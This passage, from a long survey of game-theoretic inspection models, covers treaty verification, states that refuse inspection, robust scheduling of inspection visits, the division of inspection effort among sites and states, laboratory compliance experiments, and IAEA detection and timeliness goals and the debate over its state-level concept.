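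The number of suspects also matters. In Baliga and colleagues' model with several possible attackers, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others become more likely to attack too. The defender suspects the aggressive one more and the others less, so the others have less retaliation to fear.

### What O'Neill's model leaves out

Only one side in the model can cheat, and it either violates the agreement or complies. The inspector can't make a mild accusation or ask for another visit. Both sides know the identification curve, and the inspector knows all of the inspectee's payoffs except the gain. O'Neill says being unsure of the other payoffs would complicate the formulas without changing the basic results. He also assumes that the inspector can't commit to a standard of evidence in advance, because he sees no reason a government would keep to one that had become harmful to it.

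*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) allows commitment and assumes the inspector considers only three types of rival: a violator, which always cheats; a complier, which never does; and a deterrable type, which complies if the alarm is sensitive enough. If the deterrable type is likely enough, the inspector should set the alarm to deter it. Otherwise, the inspector does better to give up on deterrence and base the alarm setting only on its prior belief.

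In one case, the inspector does best not to verify at all. Suppose violators are ruled out, and challenging a violation repairs none of the damage, so that a equals c. If π is the probability of the deterrable type and α is the false alarm rate needed to deter it, verification does more harm than good when

eα > πc.

With a loss of 100 from any violation, a loss of 10 from a false accusation and an α of 0.05, this is true if π is below 0.5 per cent. Weissenberger, writing as American views of the Soviet Union were changing, notes that lighter verification makes sense as the complier type becomes more likely.

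### A state that refuses inspection

An inspectee can also refuse to let inspectors in. *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) models a state that may be building a nuclear bomb and an enemy that could destroy it. The state can build the bomb, refrain from building it but keep its facilities closed, or refrain and open them to prove its innocence. If the facilities stay closed, the enemy uses an intelligence service, which is sometimes wrong, to decide whether to attack.

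The enemy doesn't know which of two types it faces. A Deterrer wants to avoid an attack. A Provocateur without a bomb would like to be attacked, because an unjustified strike would win it support at home and abroad. In the notation above, the Provocateur's loss f from a false accusation is negative. For both types, the best outcome is to have a bomb and be left alone, and the worst is to build one and lose it in an attack.

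Suppose first that the enemy knows it faces a Provocateur, which never opens its facilities. The next table uses payoffs from an example by Jelnov and colleagues, in which the enemy prefers to attack if it thinks a bomb is more than 40 per cent likely. Accuracy is the chance that the intelligence report is correct, whether or not there is a bomb. The last column gives their results, and the others follow from their formulas.

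| Accuracy | Provocateur builds | Probability of a bomb after a report of one | Attack after a report of a bomb | Attack after a report of no bomb | Chance of an attack on an unarmed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67% | 86% | 100% | 48% | 20% |
| 80% | 73% | 91% | 100% | 38% | 14% |
| 90% | 7% | 40% | 99% | 0% | 9% |

Raising the accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent makes building a bomb so risky that the Provocateur rarely does it. A report of a bomb is then more likely to be wrong than right, for the same reason that O'Neill's improved indicator leaves more doubt.

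Raising the accuracy of the reports from 75 to 80 per cent makes the Provocateur more likely to build a bomb. At both levels of accuracy, the enemy sometimes attacks after a report of no bomb, but it is willing to do so only if there is still a 40 per cent chance that a bomb exists. As the reports become more accurate, that chance stays at 40 per cent only if the Provocateur builds more often. The extra cheating in O'Neill's second example happens for the same reason.

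When the enemy doesn't know which type it faces, the model still has a single equilibrium, except at a few borderline values, but its form depends on the payoffs and beliefs. If the Deterrer values being left alone without a bomb highly enough, it opens its facilities. Only a Provocateur would then refuse inspection, and the results in the table apply.

If the Deterrer values this much less, and the enemy thinks a Provocateur is unlikely, the enemy becomes aggressive. In another of the paper's examples, the enemy's intelligence is 90 per cent accurate and the probability of a Provocateur is 14 per cent. The Deterrer opens its facilities only about 2 per cent of the time and otherwise builds, while the Provocateur never builds and hopes for an attack. A state that refuses inspection is therefore very likely to be an armed Deterrer. Even after a report of no bomb, there is a 40 per cent chance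 that the state has one, and the enemy attacks after half of such reports. By the paper's formulas, there is about a 6 per cent chance that the enemy will attack an unarmed state that its own intelligence had correctly cleared.

If the Deterrer still places little value on being left alone, but a Provocateur is likely and the intelligence is good, the enemy attacks after only some reports of a bomb, because it suspects that such a report may be a false alarm about a Provocateur. It never attacks after a report of no bomb. The Deterrer takes advantage of this caution and always builds.

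A refusal is therefore evidence too, but its meaning depends on which types would refuse. Saddam Hussein did not cooperate fully with inspectors before the 2003 invasion, although Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that this is consistent with his being a Provocateur. But the case fits their model poorly, because they assume a limited strike on weapons facilities, whereas the invasion removed his government. They also discuss a model by Baliga and Sjöström in which a weak state keeps its facilities closed so that uncertainty about its weapons will deter an attack. That could also explain Saddam's behaviour.

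The model also makes inspection unrealistically powerful, because it assumes that a state can prove its innocence beyond doubt by opening its facilities. A real state might show inspectors every site they ask to see and still be unable to prove that it has no others.

### What a detection target has to specify

A target for the detection probability means little without a false alarm rate. O'Neill's original indicator can match the improved indicator's detection probability of 76 per cent if the inspector also accuses after two thirds of "innocent" readings. But the inspector would then accuse 73 per cent of compliant inspectees, compared with 10 per cent using the improved indicator.

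The target must also account for how ready governments are to act. The next table keeps the improved indicator and the other assumptions of O'Neill's first example, but varies how sure the inspector must be before accusing. The results follow from his equations.

| Certainty required before accusing | "Guilty" readings acted on | Detection probability p | False alarm probability α | Probability of a violation |
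|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64% | 0.49 | 6.4% | 4% |
| 50% | 62% | 0.47 | 6.2% | 12% |
| 75% | 55% | 0.42 | 5.5% | 28% |
| 90% | 41% | 0.31 | 4.1% | 54% |
| 95% | 29% | 0.22 | 2.9% | 71% |

Tests of the indicator would show a hit rate of 76 per cent in every row. But if governments insist on being 90 per cent sure before they accuse anybody, the rival cheats 54 per cent of the time. That is about as often as it cheated when the inspector had the original indicator and needed to be only 50 per cent sure.

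## Can inspections be planned without knowing the rivals' gains?

Every detection target so far depends on an estimate of the rival's gain ratio. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that in many applications analysts can estimate the payoffs only very roughly, or not at all. An inspectorate drawing up a schedule must still decide how much to inspect and how to distribute that effort over dates and sites. The amount depends heavily on the rival's payoffs, but in many models the best distribution does not.

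### One visit and three possible dates

In the earlier example with four quarters and one interim visit, the inspector does best to choose among the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. This limits a well-timed violation to an average of 11/6 quarters. As before, d is the inspectee's gain for each quarter a violation lasts.

An inspectee that violates loses b whichever starting date it chooses, because the inspection at the end of the year will catch it if no earlier one does. Its choice of date affects only how long the violation lasts. The inspectee wants a long violation and the inspector wants a short one, so the contest over dates is zero-sum even though the whole game is not. Doubling d doubles the value of every quarter, and raising b makes every starting date worse by the same amount. Neither change affects which dates are best, so the inspector can plan its inspections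 without knowing b or d.

Avenhaus and Krieger prove that the plan is an equilibrium strategy in both cases. If b/d is below 11/6, the inspectee violates, starting the violation at the beginning of the year with probability 1/3, after the first quarter with probability 1/6 and after the second with probability 1/2. If b/d is above 11/6, the inspectee complies, and the inspector can keep the same plan. They call such a plan robust because the inspector does not need to know which case applies.

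This plan is even more useful to an inspector that is unsure of its rival's type. Every plan has some starting date from which a violation lasts at least 11/6 quarters on average, so no plan can deter a type whose b/d is below 11/6. The robust plan deters every type whose b/d is above that and keeps violations by the other types as short as possible. The inspector's prior belief, which strongly affected the detection target, does not affect the choice of date.

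### The cone of deterrence

When b/d is above 11/6, other plans deter as well. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities of a visit after the first, second and third quarter. A plan deters if the average length of a violation is no more than b/d for each of these starting dates:

- beginning of the year: 3 − 2q₁ − q₂ ≤ b/d
- just after the first quarter: 2 + q₁ − q₂ ≤ b/d
- just after the second quarter: 1 + q₁ + q₂ ≤ b/d

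A violation that starts after the third quarter lasts only one quarter, so a rival that wouldn't gain from the other three violations wouldn't gain from this one either. The mathematician Marc Kilgour introduced the name "cone of deterrence" for a set of plans like this in a 1992 article on choosing sites for arms control inspections.

If b/d is 3 or more, every plan is in the cone, so the inspector can come whenever it likes. When b/d is 2, the plans in the cone form a triangle when plotted by q₁ and q₂. The plans at its corners are always visiting at mid-year, choosing between the first two dates with even odds, and choosing among all three dates with equal odds. At 1.9, none of these three plans deters, and the triangle has shrunk to 16 per cent of its area at 2. At 11/6, only the robust plan is left in the cone.

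The robust plan is always inside the cone because it makes the longest average violation as short as possible, so if any plan can bring that length below b/d, this one can. Knowing that b/d is well above 2 gives an inspector only some freedom, for instance to inspect at mid-year every time because that suits its staff.

The best dates do depend on how likely the visit is to miss a violation, but the inspector can measure that by testing its own methods. If the visit detects half of all violations, Avenhaus and Krieger's model implies that the inspector should visit after the first quarter with probability 2/3 and after the second with probability 1/3. If it detects a third or fewer, the inspector should always visit after the first quarter. A missed violation runs until the end of the year, so violations that start early become the main danger.

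Choosing the number of visits is different. The next table gives the lowest b/d at which each number of visits deters cheating, if every visit reveals any violation under way and the inspector chooses the best dates.

| Interim visits per year | b/d must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1 |

An inspector that knows nothing about b and d can find the best dates for each row, but it cannot tell which row it needs. One visit will not deter a rival whose b/d is 1.5, however good the inspectors are.

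### Where the robust plan fails

The plan works for any size of gain as long as the gain grows steadily with time. Suppose a rival needs three uninterrupted quarters to finish a weapon and gains nothing before then. Under the robust plan, it can start just after the first quarter and will finish with probability 1/3, the chance that the visit has already taken place. It will try if the weapon is worth more than three times the loss from being caught. A visit that always comes at mid-year would stop the rival every time, since no violation could then last more than two quarters. The inspector therefore needs to know something about how the rival's gain builds up, though not how large it is.

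False alarms also make it harder to plan inspections without knowing the inspectee's gain. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a model with two interim visits, which can take place at any time of the year. The inspectee decides at the beginning of the year, and again after each visit, whether to start a violation. With a detection probability of 0.5 per visit and no false alarms, the visits should come after 3 and 6 months. If false alarms are possible, an inspectee who waits for a visit to pass risks being wrongly accused. Starting immediately becomes relatively more attractive, so the inspector has to come earlier. How much earlier depends on the expected loss from a false alarm, fα, compared with the inspectee's gain. If fα is a tenth of the gain from a year-long violation, the best dates are after about 2 and 4.5 months.

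For larger values of fα, the formula can put the first visit before the start of the year, and in other models it can give a probability above 1. Avenhaus and Krieger described the two-visit plan as robust in *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (2011), but their later monograph restricts this claim to the case without false alarms.

The restriction probably matters little in practice. In the monograph's example of a plan that breaks down, the false alarm probability α is above 40 per cent. Suppose instead that α is 5 per cent and that the inspectee loses two fifths as much from a false alarm as it would gain from a year-long violation. The best inspection dates are then only six and nine days earlier than they would be without false alarms. An inspector that ignores false alarms and comes after three and six months deters any rival whose loss exceeds its gain from 6.5 months of cheating. The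 exact plan would lower that to 6.3 months. Avenhaus and Krieger likewise conclude that planners can ignore false alarms when they choose dates.

### Violations that nobody saw

An inspector may also not know how much its rival has already gained from undetected violations. Von Stengel extends Dresher's game, in which the inspectee can count the inspector's visits, by letting the inspectee violate several times. The inspectee keeps the reward from each successful violation, and the game ends when it is caught. The rewards can differ between violations. For example, a state that steals nuclear material in stages may gain most from the theft that gives it enough for a bomb.

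In von Stengel's game, the inspector's equilibrium plan depends on the number of periods and visits left, but not on how many violations have succeeded or how many more the inspectee intends. The inspector doesn't know whether a violation took place in a period without a visit, but it can plan the remaining visits without forming a belief about this and revising it each period.

This is easy to see if the inspectee intends only one violation. Once that violation has succeeded, the inspector's actions no longer matter, so the inspector can act as if the violation were still to come. The result is harder to explain when the inspectee intends several violations. Von Stengel looked for an intuitive reason and decided that the algebraic proof was the best explanation he had.

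The result requires the loss from being caught to be proportional to the reward at stake, so that the gain ratio r is the same for every violation. Von Stengel proves that, under his general assumptions, the result holds for no other kind of penalty. Suppose a first theft is worth 1 and a second is worth 4, but the loss from being caught is 1 in either case. With two periods and one visit left, the inspector should visit at once with probability 0.33 if the next theft would be the first, and with probability 0.44 if it would be the second. The inspector therefore needs to know whether the first theft has happened in order to choose the right probability.

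Even with proportional penalties, the inspector needs to know r. The table shows when the inspector should use a single visit in a three-period game, according to von Stengel's formula.

| Gain ratio r | Visit in period 1 | Visit in period 2 | Visit in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 14% | 71% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 31% | 31% | 38% |

As in Dresher's smaller game, the inspector would rather save its visit. When r is small, a slight chance of a visit is enough to deter an early violation, so the inspector can usually wait until the last period. When r is large, it has to risk using the visit earlier.

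A moderate error about the gain ratio r does limited damage. If the inspector plans for a ratio of 1 and the rival's ratio is 4, a rival that intends one violation can expect to gain 0.69 times the reward, compared with 0.62 under the right plan. So the plan for von Stengel's game is robust to what the inspector missed in earlier periods and to the size of the rewards, but only partly to the gain ratio. The plan for interim visits doesn't depend on the gain ratio, because there the violator always incurs b in the end, whereas in von Stengel's game it may never do so.

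### Several sites in one state

Avenhaus and Krieger also consider a state with several facilities that share a single interim visit. The state may start a violation at any one facility, and its gain grows with time at the same rate everywhere. The visit is more likely to detect a violation at some facilities than others.

The inspector should choose each facility with a probability inversely proportional to the detection probability there. If a visit detects 90 per cent of violations at one facility and 60 per cent at another, the inspector should visit the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6. The chance of detection is then 36 per cent at both, so neither is a safer place for the state to cheat. The best date for the visit is a little over three months into the year, whichever facility the inspector chooses. None of this depends on the state's payoffs. They affect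 only whether the plan deters cheating, which in this example requires a loss greater than the gain from about 8.8 months of cheating.

Fixed rules about who gets a visit can conflict with such a plan. Avenhaus and Krieger developed the model for European stores of spent nuclear fuel, where each store had to have at least a 20 per cent chance of an inspection every year. With six or more stores and one visit a year, no plan can satisfy that rule. Even with two stores, the best plan can break it. If a visit always detects a violation at one store but only 20 per cent of the time at the other, the best plan gives the first store a 17 per cent chance of a visit. Oddly, the inspector could make its best plan satisfy the rule by inspecting the first store less thoroughly.

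### Several states with different incentives

Making detection equally likely at every site is right when a single state would gain equally from cheating at any of them. An agency that inspects several states can't assume equal gains. If it aims for a p of 0.50 everywhere, it assumes that every state's gain ratio is below 1, whether or not anyone has examined the states' motives. The statistician Carl Bennett criticised this kind of technical solution to a political problem.

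The agency must also decide whether to divide its inspectors among the states or send them all to one. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort*, study this choice for two states and a fixed amount of inspection. They find that the best choice depends on the detection function, which gives the probability of detecting a violation for each level of effort. If the function is concave, so that each extra day of inspection raises the probability by less than the one before, the agency should divide its effort between the states in fixed shares. If it is convex, so that each extra day raises the probability by more, the agency should concentrate on one state, chosen at random.

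Repeated searches of the same building are likely to have diminishing returns, because the inspectors look in the most promising places first. A stocktake may have increasing returns if a shortage shows up only when the inspectors have measured nearly everything. If a violator has broken one seal out of 100, checking the seals one by one has constant returns, because each check adds one percentage point to the chance of finding the broken one.

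For example, suppose two states have gain ratios of 0.25 and 3, so their deterrence thresholds are 0.20 and 0.75. Let x be the number of days inspectors spend in a state, up to 10. The table gives the total days needed for three plans under three invented detection functions.

| Plan | Diminishing returns, p = √(x/10) | Constant returns, p = x/10 | Increasing returns, p = (x/10)² |
|---|---|---|---|
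| Fixed shares, with p at 0.20 and 0.75 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 13.1 |
| All days in one state, chosen by lot | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Fixed shares, with p at 0.75 in both states | 11.3 | 15.0 | 17.3 |

With diminishing returns, the agency needs less than half a day in the low-gain state and about five and a half days in the high-gain state. With increasing returns, it does better to choose which state to visit at random, with a 79 per cent chance of choosing the high-gain state. Each state must decide whether to cheat before it learns which one was chosen.

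The choice between sharing effort and drawing lots depends only on the detection function, which inspectors can study by testing their methods. But the sizes of the shares and the odds in the draw depend on the two gain ratios. An agency that inspects several states therefore needs political judgements to distribute its effort as well as to set the total.

An agency that avoids those judgements, because it doesn't know which state has the high gain ratio or won't say so, has to aim for a p of 0.75 in both. With diminishing returns, that takes 11.3 days instead of 6.0. If it compromises on a p of 0.50 for both states, it needs 5.0 days, only one fewer than the 6.0-day plan that deters both, and the high-gain state still violates. Avenhaus and Kilgour similarly find that fixing the distribution of effort in advance can be very inefficient.

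Even if the agency knows which state is the high-gain one, it may fail to deter that state if it misjudges how much the state would gain. Suppose the state's gain ratio is 4 instead of 3, which raises its threshold to 0.80. With diminishing returns, the six days no longer deter it. Moving days from the low-gain state would not help, because even all six days in the high-gain state give a p of only about 0.78, and the low-gain state would then violate too.

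Modellers have looked for more objective ways to divide inspections among states. Kilgour and Avenhaus (1994) addressed the problem in *The optimal distribution of IAEA inspection effort*, a report for Canada's foreign ministry. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) extends the two-state model to several countries, each acting in its own interest, and offers a method for assigning inspectors to facilities. In *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, Avenhaus and Canty (2011) look for a rational way to divide resources under the non-proliferation treaty, in keeping with the treaty's original stress on objectivity. A formal model can make the division consistent and open to scrutiny, but somebody still has to supply the gain ratios. An agency that differentiates between states, as the IAEA does, has to defend those judgements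 to them.

### Rivals with unknown resources

An inspector may be sure that a rival will cheat and be unsure only about what it has to hide. In *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, McCann and Dahan analyse such a case, the game of hidden items mentioned earlier, in which the adversaries are smugglers. Each location can hold a limited number of items. The inspector can send at most one detector, such as a scanner or a dog team, to each location, and the detectors vary in quality.

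In the paper's equilibrium, the locations fall into zones by the value of the items the inspector expects to find there. The best detectors go to the zone with the highest expected value per location, and the inspector rotates detectors so that every location in a zone has the same detection probability. The zones depend on the inspector's beliefs about the smugglers' items and on the space at each location, but not on the quality of the detectors, so the inspector gains nothing by keeping that quality secret.

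In McCann and Dahan's game, the inspector doesn't know the smugglers' resources. The smugglers always hide their items, so better detection increases seizures but doesn't deter anyone. An inspector who misjudges their resources only puts some detectors in the wrong places, whereas one who misjudges a rival's gain in the deterrence models can fail to deter a whole type of rival.

McCann and Dahan use data on drug seizures and container traffic to estimate that better intelligence, by reducing uncertainty about shipments, would let inspectors seize up to $20.04 million more in drugs each year at ports in California and up to $7.38 million more in Florida. For an agency that wants to deter cheating rather than increase seizures, intelligence about gains can reduce the amount of inspection it needs. In the two-state example, knowing which state had more to gain reduced the 11.3 days by more than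 five.

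## Do experiments and real inspectorates bear the models out?

The models predict a sharp switch, so an inspectee with a gain ratio of 1 should always violate when the detection probability is 0.49 and never when it is 0.51. Economists can test this in a laboratory by paying people according to the game's payoffs, so that they know what each player stands to gain.

In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had 114 students at Purdue University each choose 61 times between complying and violating. Students who complied paid a fixed amount of experimental money. Students who violated paid a fine only if a computer selected them for inspection.

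The rules came from a 1988 model by the economist Winston Harrington, in which an inspectee's record determines how closely the inspector watches it. Students in a lenient group faced a 20 per cent chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in a strict group faced a 50 per cent chance and a fine of 300. Violators caught in the lenient group moved to the strict one. Students in the strict group who complied during an inspection had either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of returning to the lenient one. Complying cost 200, more than the average fine of 150 for violating in the strict group, but the prospect of returning to the lenient group could make it worth paying.

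The next table shows how often students in the strict group violated. The third column, derived from the paper's payoff formulas, compares a student's expected earnings from always violating with the earnings from complying.

| Cost of complying | Chance of return | Earnings from violating, relative to complying | Predicted violations | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | −36% | 0% | 15% |
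| 100 | 90% | −29% | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | −20% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | −20% | 0% | 37% |
| 375 | 90% | +4% | 100% | 64% |
| 200 | 10% | +10% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 10% | +231% | 100% | 81% |

Students violated more often when it paid better, but they did not always choose the option that paid more. When violating would cost them a fifth of their earnings, they still violated between 22 and 37 per cent of the time. When it paid slightly better than complying, they violated only about half to two thirds of the time.

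Cason and Gangadharan found that every student violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15 per cent of the time, so the averages did not come from a mixture of people who always cheated and people who always complied. Risk aversion did not explain the pattern either. The data fitted a model in which people make mistakes, but make fewer of them when mistakes cost more.

### A margin for error

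With only two options, that model gives the probability of a violation as

v = 1/(1 + e^x), where x = [(b + d)p − d]/μ.

The numerator of x is how much better complying pays than violating, and μ measures how prone the inspectee is to error. At the deterrence threshold the numerator is zero, so v is one half. An inspector that wants a lower v has to aim for

p = r/(1 + r) + s × ln((1 − v)/v),

where s is μ divided by b + d. The first term is the basic threshold and the second is a margin for error. The table uses two invented values of s.

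| Accepted chance of a violation | r = 1, s = 0.02 | r = 1, s = 0.05 | r = 4, s = 0.02 | r = 4, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.89 | impossible |

The inspector needs a margin above the threshold even when it knows the rival's gain exactly. With s at 0.05, keeping the chance of a violation to 5 per cent takes a p of 0.95 for a rival with a gain ratio of 4, the same p needed for an error-free rival with a ratio of 19. An inspection that is efficient in Avenhaus and Krieger's sense, with p barely above the threshold, would fail to deter cheating almost half the time. Cason and Gangadharan raise the same objection to Harrington's cheapest enforcement plan, which leaves firms only slightly better off complying.

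Errors and unknown gains are hard to tell apart, because the formula for v also describes a rival that never errs but whose payoff from violating includes a random amount that the inspector can't see. If the inspector already has a smooth belief about the gain ratio, the effects of error partly cancel, because some types below the cutoff violate by mistake and some above it comply by mistake. But when the tolerated risk is low, there are usually more types just below the cutoff than just above it, so errors add violations on balance.

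The experiment is much weaker evidence about how large a state's margin should be. The students' μ was 976 experimental dollars, about a third of the fines they would have paid in the strict group if they had violated in every round of an average ten-round sequence and been caught each time. With that much error, an inspectee with a gain ratio of 1 would violate 18 per cent of the time even if detection were certain. But the stakes were small, since 1,500 experimental dollars were worth one US dollar and the fine of 300 was therefore 20 cents. Students violated only 49 per cent of the time in the case where they should always have done so, and complying throughout that case in the strict group would have cost them about 16 cents.

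A government deciding whether to build a secret weapon has far more reason to think carefully than the students did. But the students improved with practice, as μ fell from 1,144 in the early sequences to 747 in the later ones, and a government gets little practice at breaking treaties. It also has to estimate the chance of detection, which the experimenters told the students. Governments decide in groups, and Cason and Gangadharan leave open whether groups make fewer mistakes than individuals.

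Evidence from working inspectorates is thinner, because nobody observes the violations that inspectors miss. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills in which regulators inspected known violators more often for one or two quarters after a violation, much as Harrington's model assumes. In a study of Canadian petroleum storage sites, inspections only slightly deterred later violations.

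### When the inspector is a person

The computer in the Purdue experiment inspected at fixed odds whatever the students did. The experiment therefore couldn't test Tsebelis's claim that heavier penalties reduce inspections and leave offences unchanged, because that claim depends on how inspectors react.

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested that claim in a laboratory game, and the results supported the predicted fall in inspections. But Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, report from two laboratory experiments that heavier punishment also reduced crime. They attribute this to people thinking only a few steps ahead. A would-be thief who sees the fine double and expects the inspectors to carry on as before steals less, but one who thought a step further would expect the inspectors to relax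 and would go back to stealing.

Governments employ people to reason that one step further, so the paradox may be a greater danger between states than among students, at least where skipping a visit saves the inspector something.

Rewarding compliance is an alternative to punishing violations, but in theory it can increase violations if the inspector pays the reward. If Munich's transport network gave one mark to every passenger found with a ticket, checks would break even only when 4.1 per cent of passengers rode without a ticket, instead of 2.5 per cent. The network would check less, and more people would dodge fares. *Inducing Good Behavior*, an experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues (2014), compared fines with bonuses in an inspection game. Fines reduced violations, as the theory predicts, while bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

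### The detection goals of the IAEA

In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA says it aims partly to deter states, "through the risk of early detection", from using nuclear material for forbidden purposes. It expects better detection to deter more. It puts numbers on detection but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

The IAEA works with detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent, which it calls low, medium and high. The choice depends on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection, according to the agency's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The agency uses the higher probabilities for material that can go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation.

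Inspectors turn the chosen probability into a number of items to check. If a store holds N items, and a state would have to empty at least D of them to get enough material for a bomb, the agency's formula for the sample size is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

rounded up, where β is the accepted probability of a miss. For plutonium, the agency counts 8 kilograms as enough. The next table applies the formula to an invented store of 200 drums with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, so that D is 4. The last column adds the highest gain ratio that the basic model says each level would deter.

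| Level | Detection probability | Drums to check | Highest gain ratio deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 11 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 32 | 1 |
| High | 0.90 | 88 | 9 |

The 90 per cent is a goal for choosing the sample, and the achieved probability can be lower. If the instrument detects an emptied drum only 70 per cent of the time, checking 88 drums gives a p of about 0.77, which deters cheating at gain ratios up to about 3.4. A state could also take a little from many drums. The sample is then more likely to include a drum with something missing, but the inspectors need more precise measurements to detect the loss. The agency usually sets the false alarm probability at around 1 per cent to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate.

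Inspectors also have to detect a violation in time. The IAEA estimates each material's conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. These estimates and the agency's timeliness goals are as follows.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
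| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Even so, the goal for metal is lenient, because a state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the parts well before the next one. Cameras and seals help cover the time between inspections, and some transmit their readings remotely. At the end of 2013, the IAEA had 278 remote monitoring systems at 123 facilities.

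These goals don't depend on how much a particular state wants a bomb. The agency drew up the rules behind them, its Safeguards Criteria, between 1988 and 1995, on the assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon.

The IAEA does have something like a prior belief. In another publication, it says deterrence is relevant in "very few cases, if any", because states conclude safeguards agreements by choice. If so, most inspections reassure neighbours about states that would have complied anyway. The 90 per cent level then matters for a handful of states at most, though the damage from a missed bomb programme may still justify it.

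### Who may get less inspection?

In the early 1990s, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme outside the facilities it had declared. The IAEA began to look at each state as a whole, an approach it has called the state-level concept since 2004. It draws up a plan for each state instead of applying the same checklist to every reactor of a given type, and concentrates on the routes by which that state could most easily obtain material for a bomb.

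The plan takes account of six "state-specific factors" listed by the IAEA. These are the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusions already drawn under it; the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities; the quality of its own accounting for nuclear material; whether inspectors can use certain methods there, such as random visits at short notice; how well the state cooperates; and the agency's past experience in the country. The factors do not include the state's intentions, and the agency says its analysis of possible routes to a bomb involves no judgement about whether a state means to take one.

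By August 2014, 53 states had individual plans. All had accepted the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and the agency had concluded that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. The agency could then inspect some of their facilities less than the Criteria would have required.

Russia led the opposition. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) reported that Russia and a few other governments feared subjective results, and that Russia had asked in September 2012 for a list of the factors. IAEA officials denied that subjectivity would be a problem, but others were less certain. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), governments also asked which states the agency would treat this way and whether third-party information would bias it.

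In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, the Russian ambassador Grigory Berdennikov (2014) argued that the old system left little room for politics because the quantity and type of material and facilities determined the inspections. He said tailored plans could become a way to press some governments and reward the loyalty of others. He considered cooperation and past experience subjective, because both rest on the agency's opinion, and thought "related technical capabilities" vague enough to cover almost anything.

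Berdennikov's other main objection was about intelligence, because interested governments could supply false allegations or use the agency to check what their spies had told them. He wanted the agency to disclose the origin of any information it hadn't collected through its own inspections, and to defend its credibility openly before its Board of Governors. That would protect a wrongly accused state, though intelligence services might then share less.

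The IAEA first answered with a 2013 report, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level*, which raised so many questions that the agency held months of consultations and then issued the longer document of 2014. In it, the IAEA promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations, and that the agency would use uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. It also denied that it aimed to shift inspections from one group of states to another. Berdennikov welcomed these assurances, as well as a resolution member states adopted by consensus that September, which called for close consultation with each state on its plan.

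Berdennikov had also complained that the list of factors was open to change. The 2022 glossary calls the list exhaustive, but still explains each factor with examples.

For an inspector unsure of its rival's type, a state's cooperation is weak evidence of its motives, because a state that meant to cheat could still file its reports on time. But prompt reports and easy access also make each visit more likely to find a violation, so a cooperative state may need fewer visits to reach the same p. The agency can defend fewer visits for that reason without claiming to know what the state wants. It could not use that defence if it set a lower p because it trusted the government, and an unknown gain ratio would require that kind of judgement.

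### Acquisition paths as a game

In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues try to make the tailored plans calculable, aiming for "differentiation without discrimination". Their method formalizes the agency's acquisition path analysis and represents a state's nuclear options as a network. The nodes are forms of material, such as spent fuel or separated plutonium. The links between them are steps the state could take, such as diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant, importing secretly or processing material at a hidden site.

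Experts grade every step from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The average of the three grades is the length of the step, and the length of a path is the sum of its steps. A computer program finds every path to weapons-usable material. The gain from completing path i without detection is then

dᵢ = l₁/lᵢ,

where lᵢ is the length of that path and l₁ the length of the shortest. The shortest path therefore has a gain of 1, and a path twice as long has a gain of 0.5. The state evades detection only if the inspectors miss every step, so the model multiplies the probabilities of a miss along the path. If inspectors would miss one step with probability 0.6 and the next with probability 0.7, p for the whole path is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58.

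The rest is the basic inspection game, with a separate gain for each path. If b is 1, the shortest path needs a p of 0.50 and the path twice as long needs 0.33. If b is 0.25, they need 0.80 and 0.67. The technical grades therefore show which paths need more inspection, but not how much, because they contain no information about b. They also measure how easy a bomb would be to obtain, not how much the government would value it, so two states with identical industries get identical gains in this model even if only one faces a nuclear-armed enemy.

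Detection at hidden sites is the other difficulty. Listner and colleagues call it an unsolved task and suggest four ways to estimate the probability.

- By analogy, a full set of measures would detect 90 per cent of hidden activities, as at declared plants. They concede that this is almost impossible to validate.
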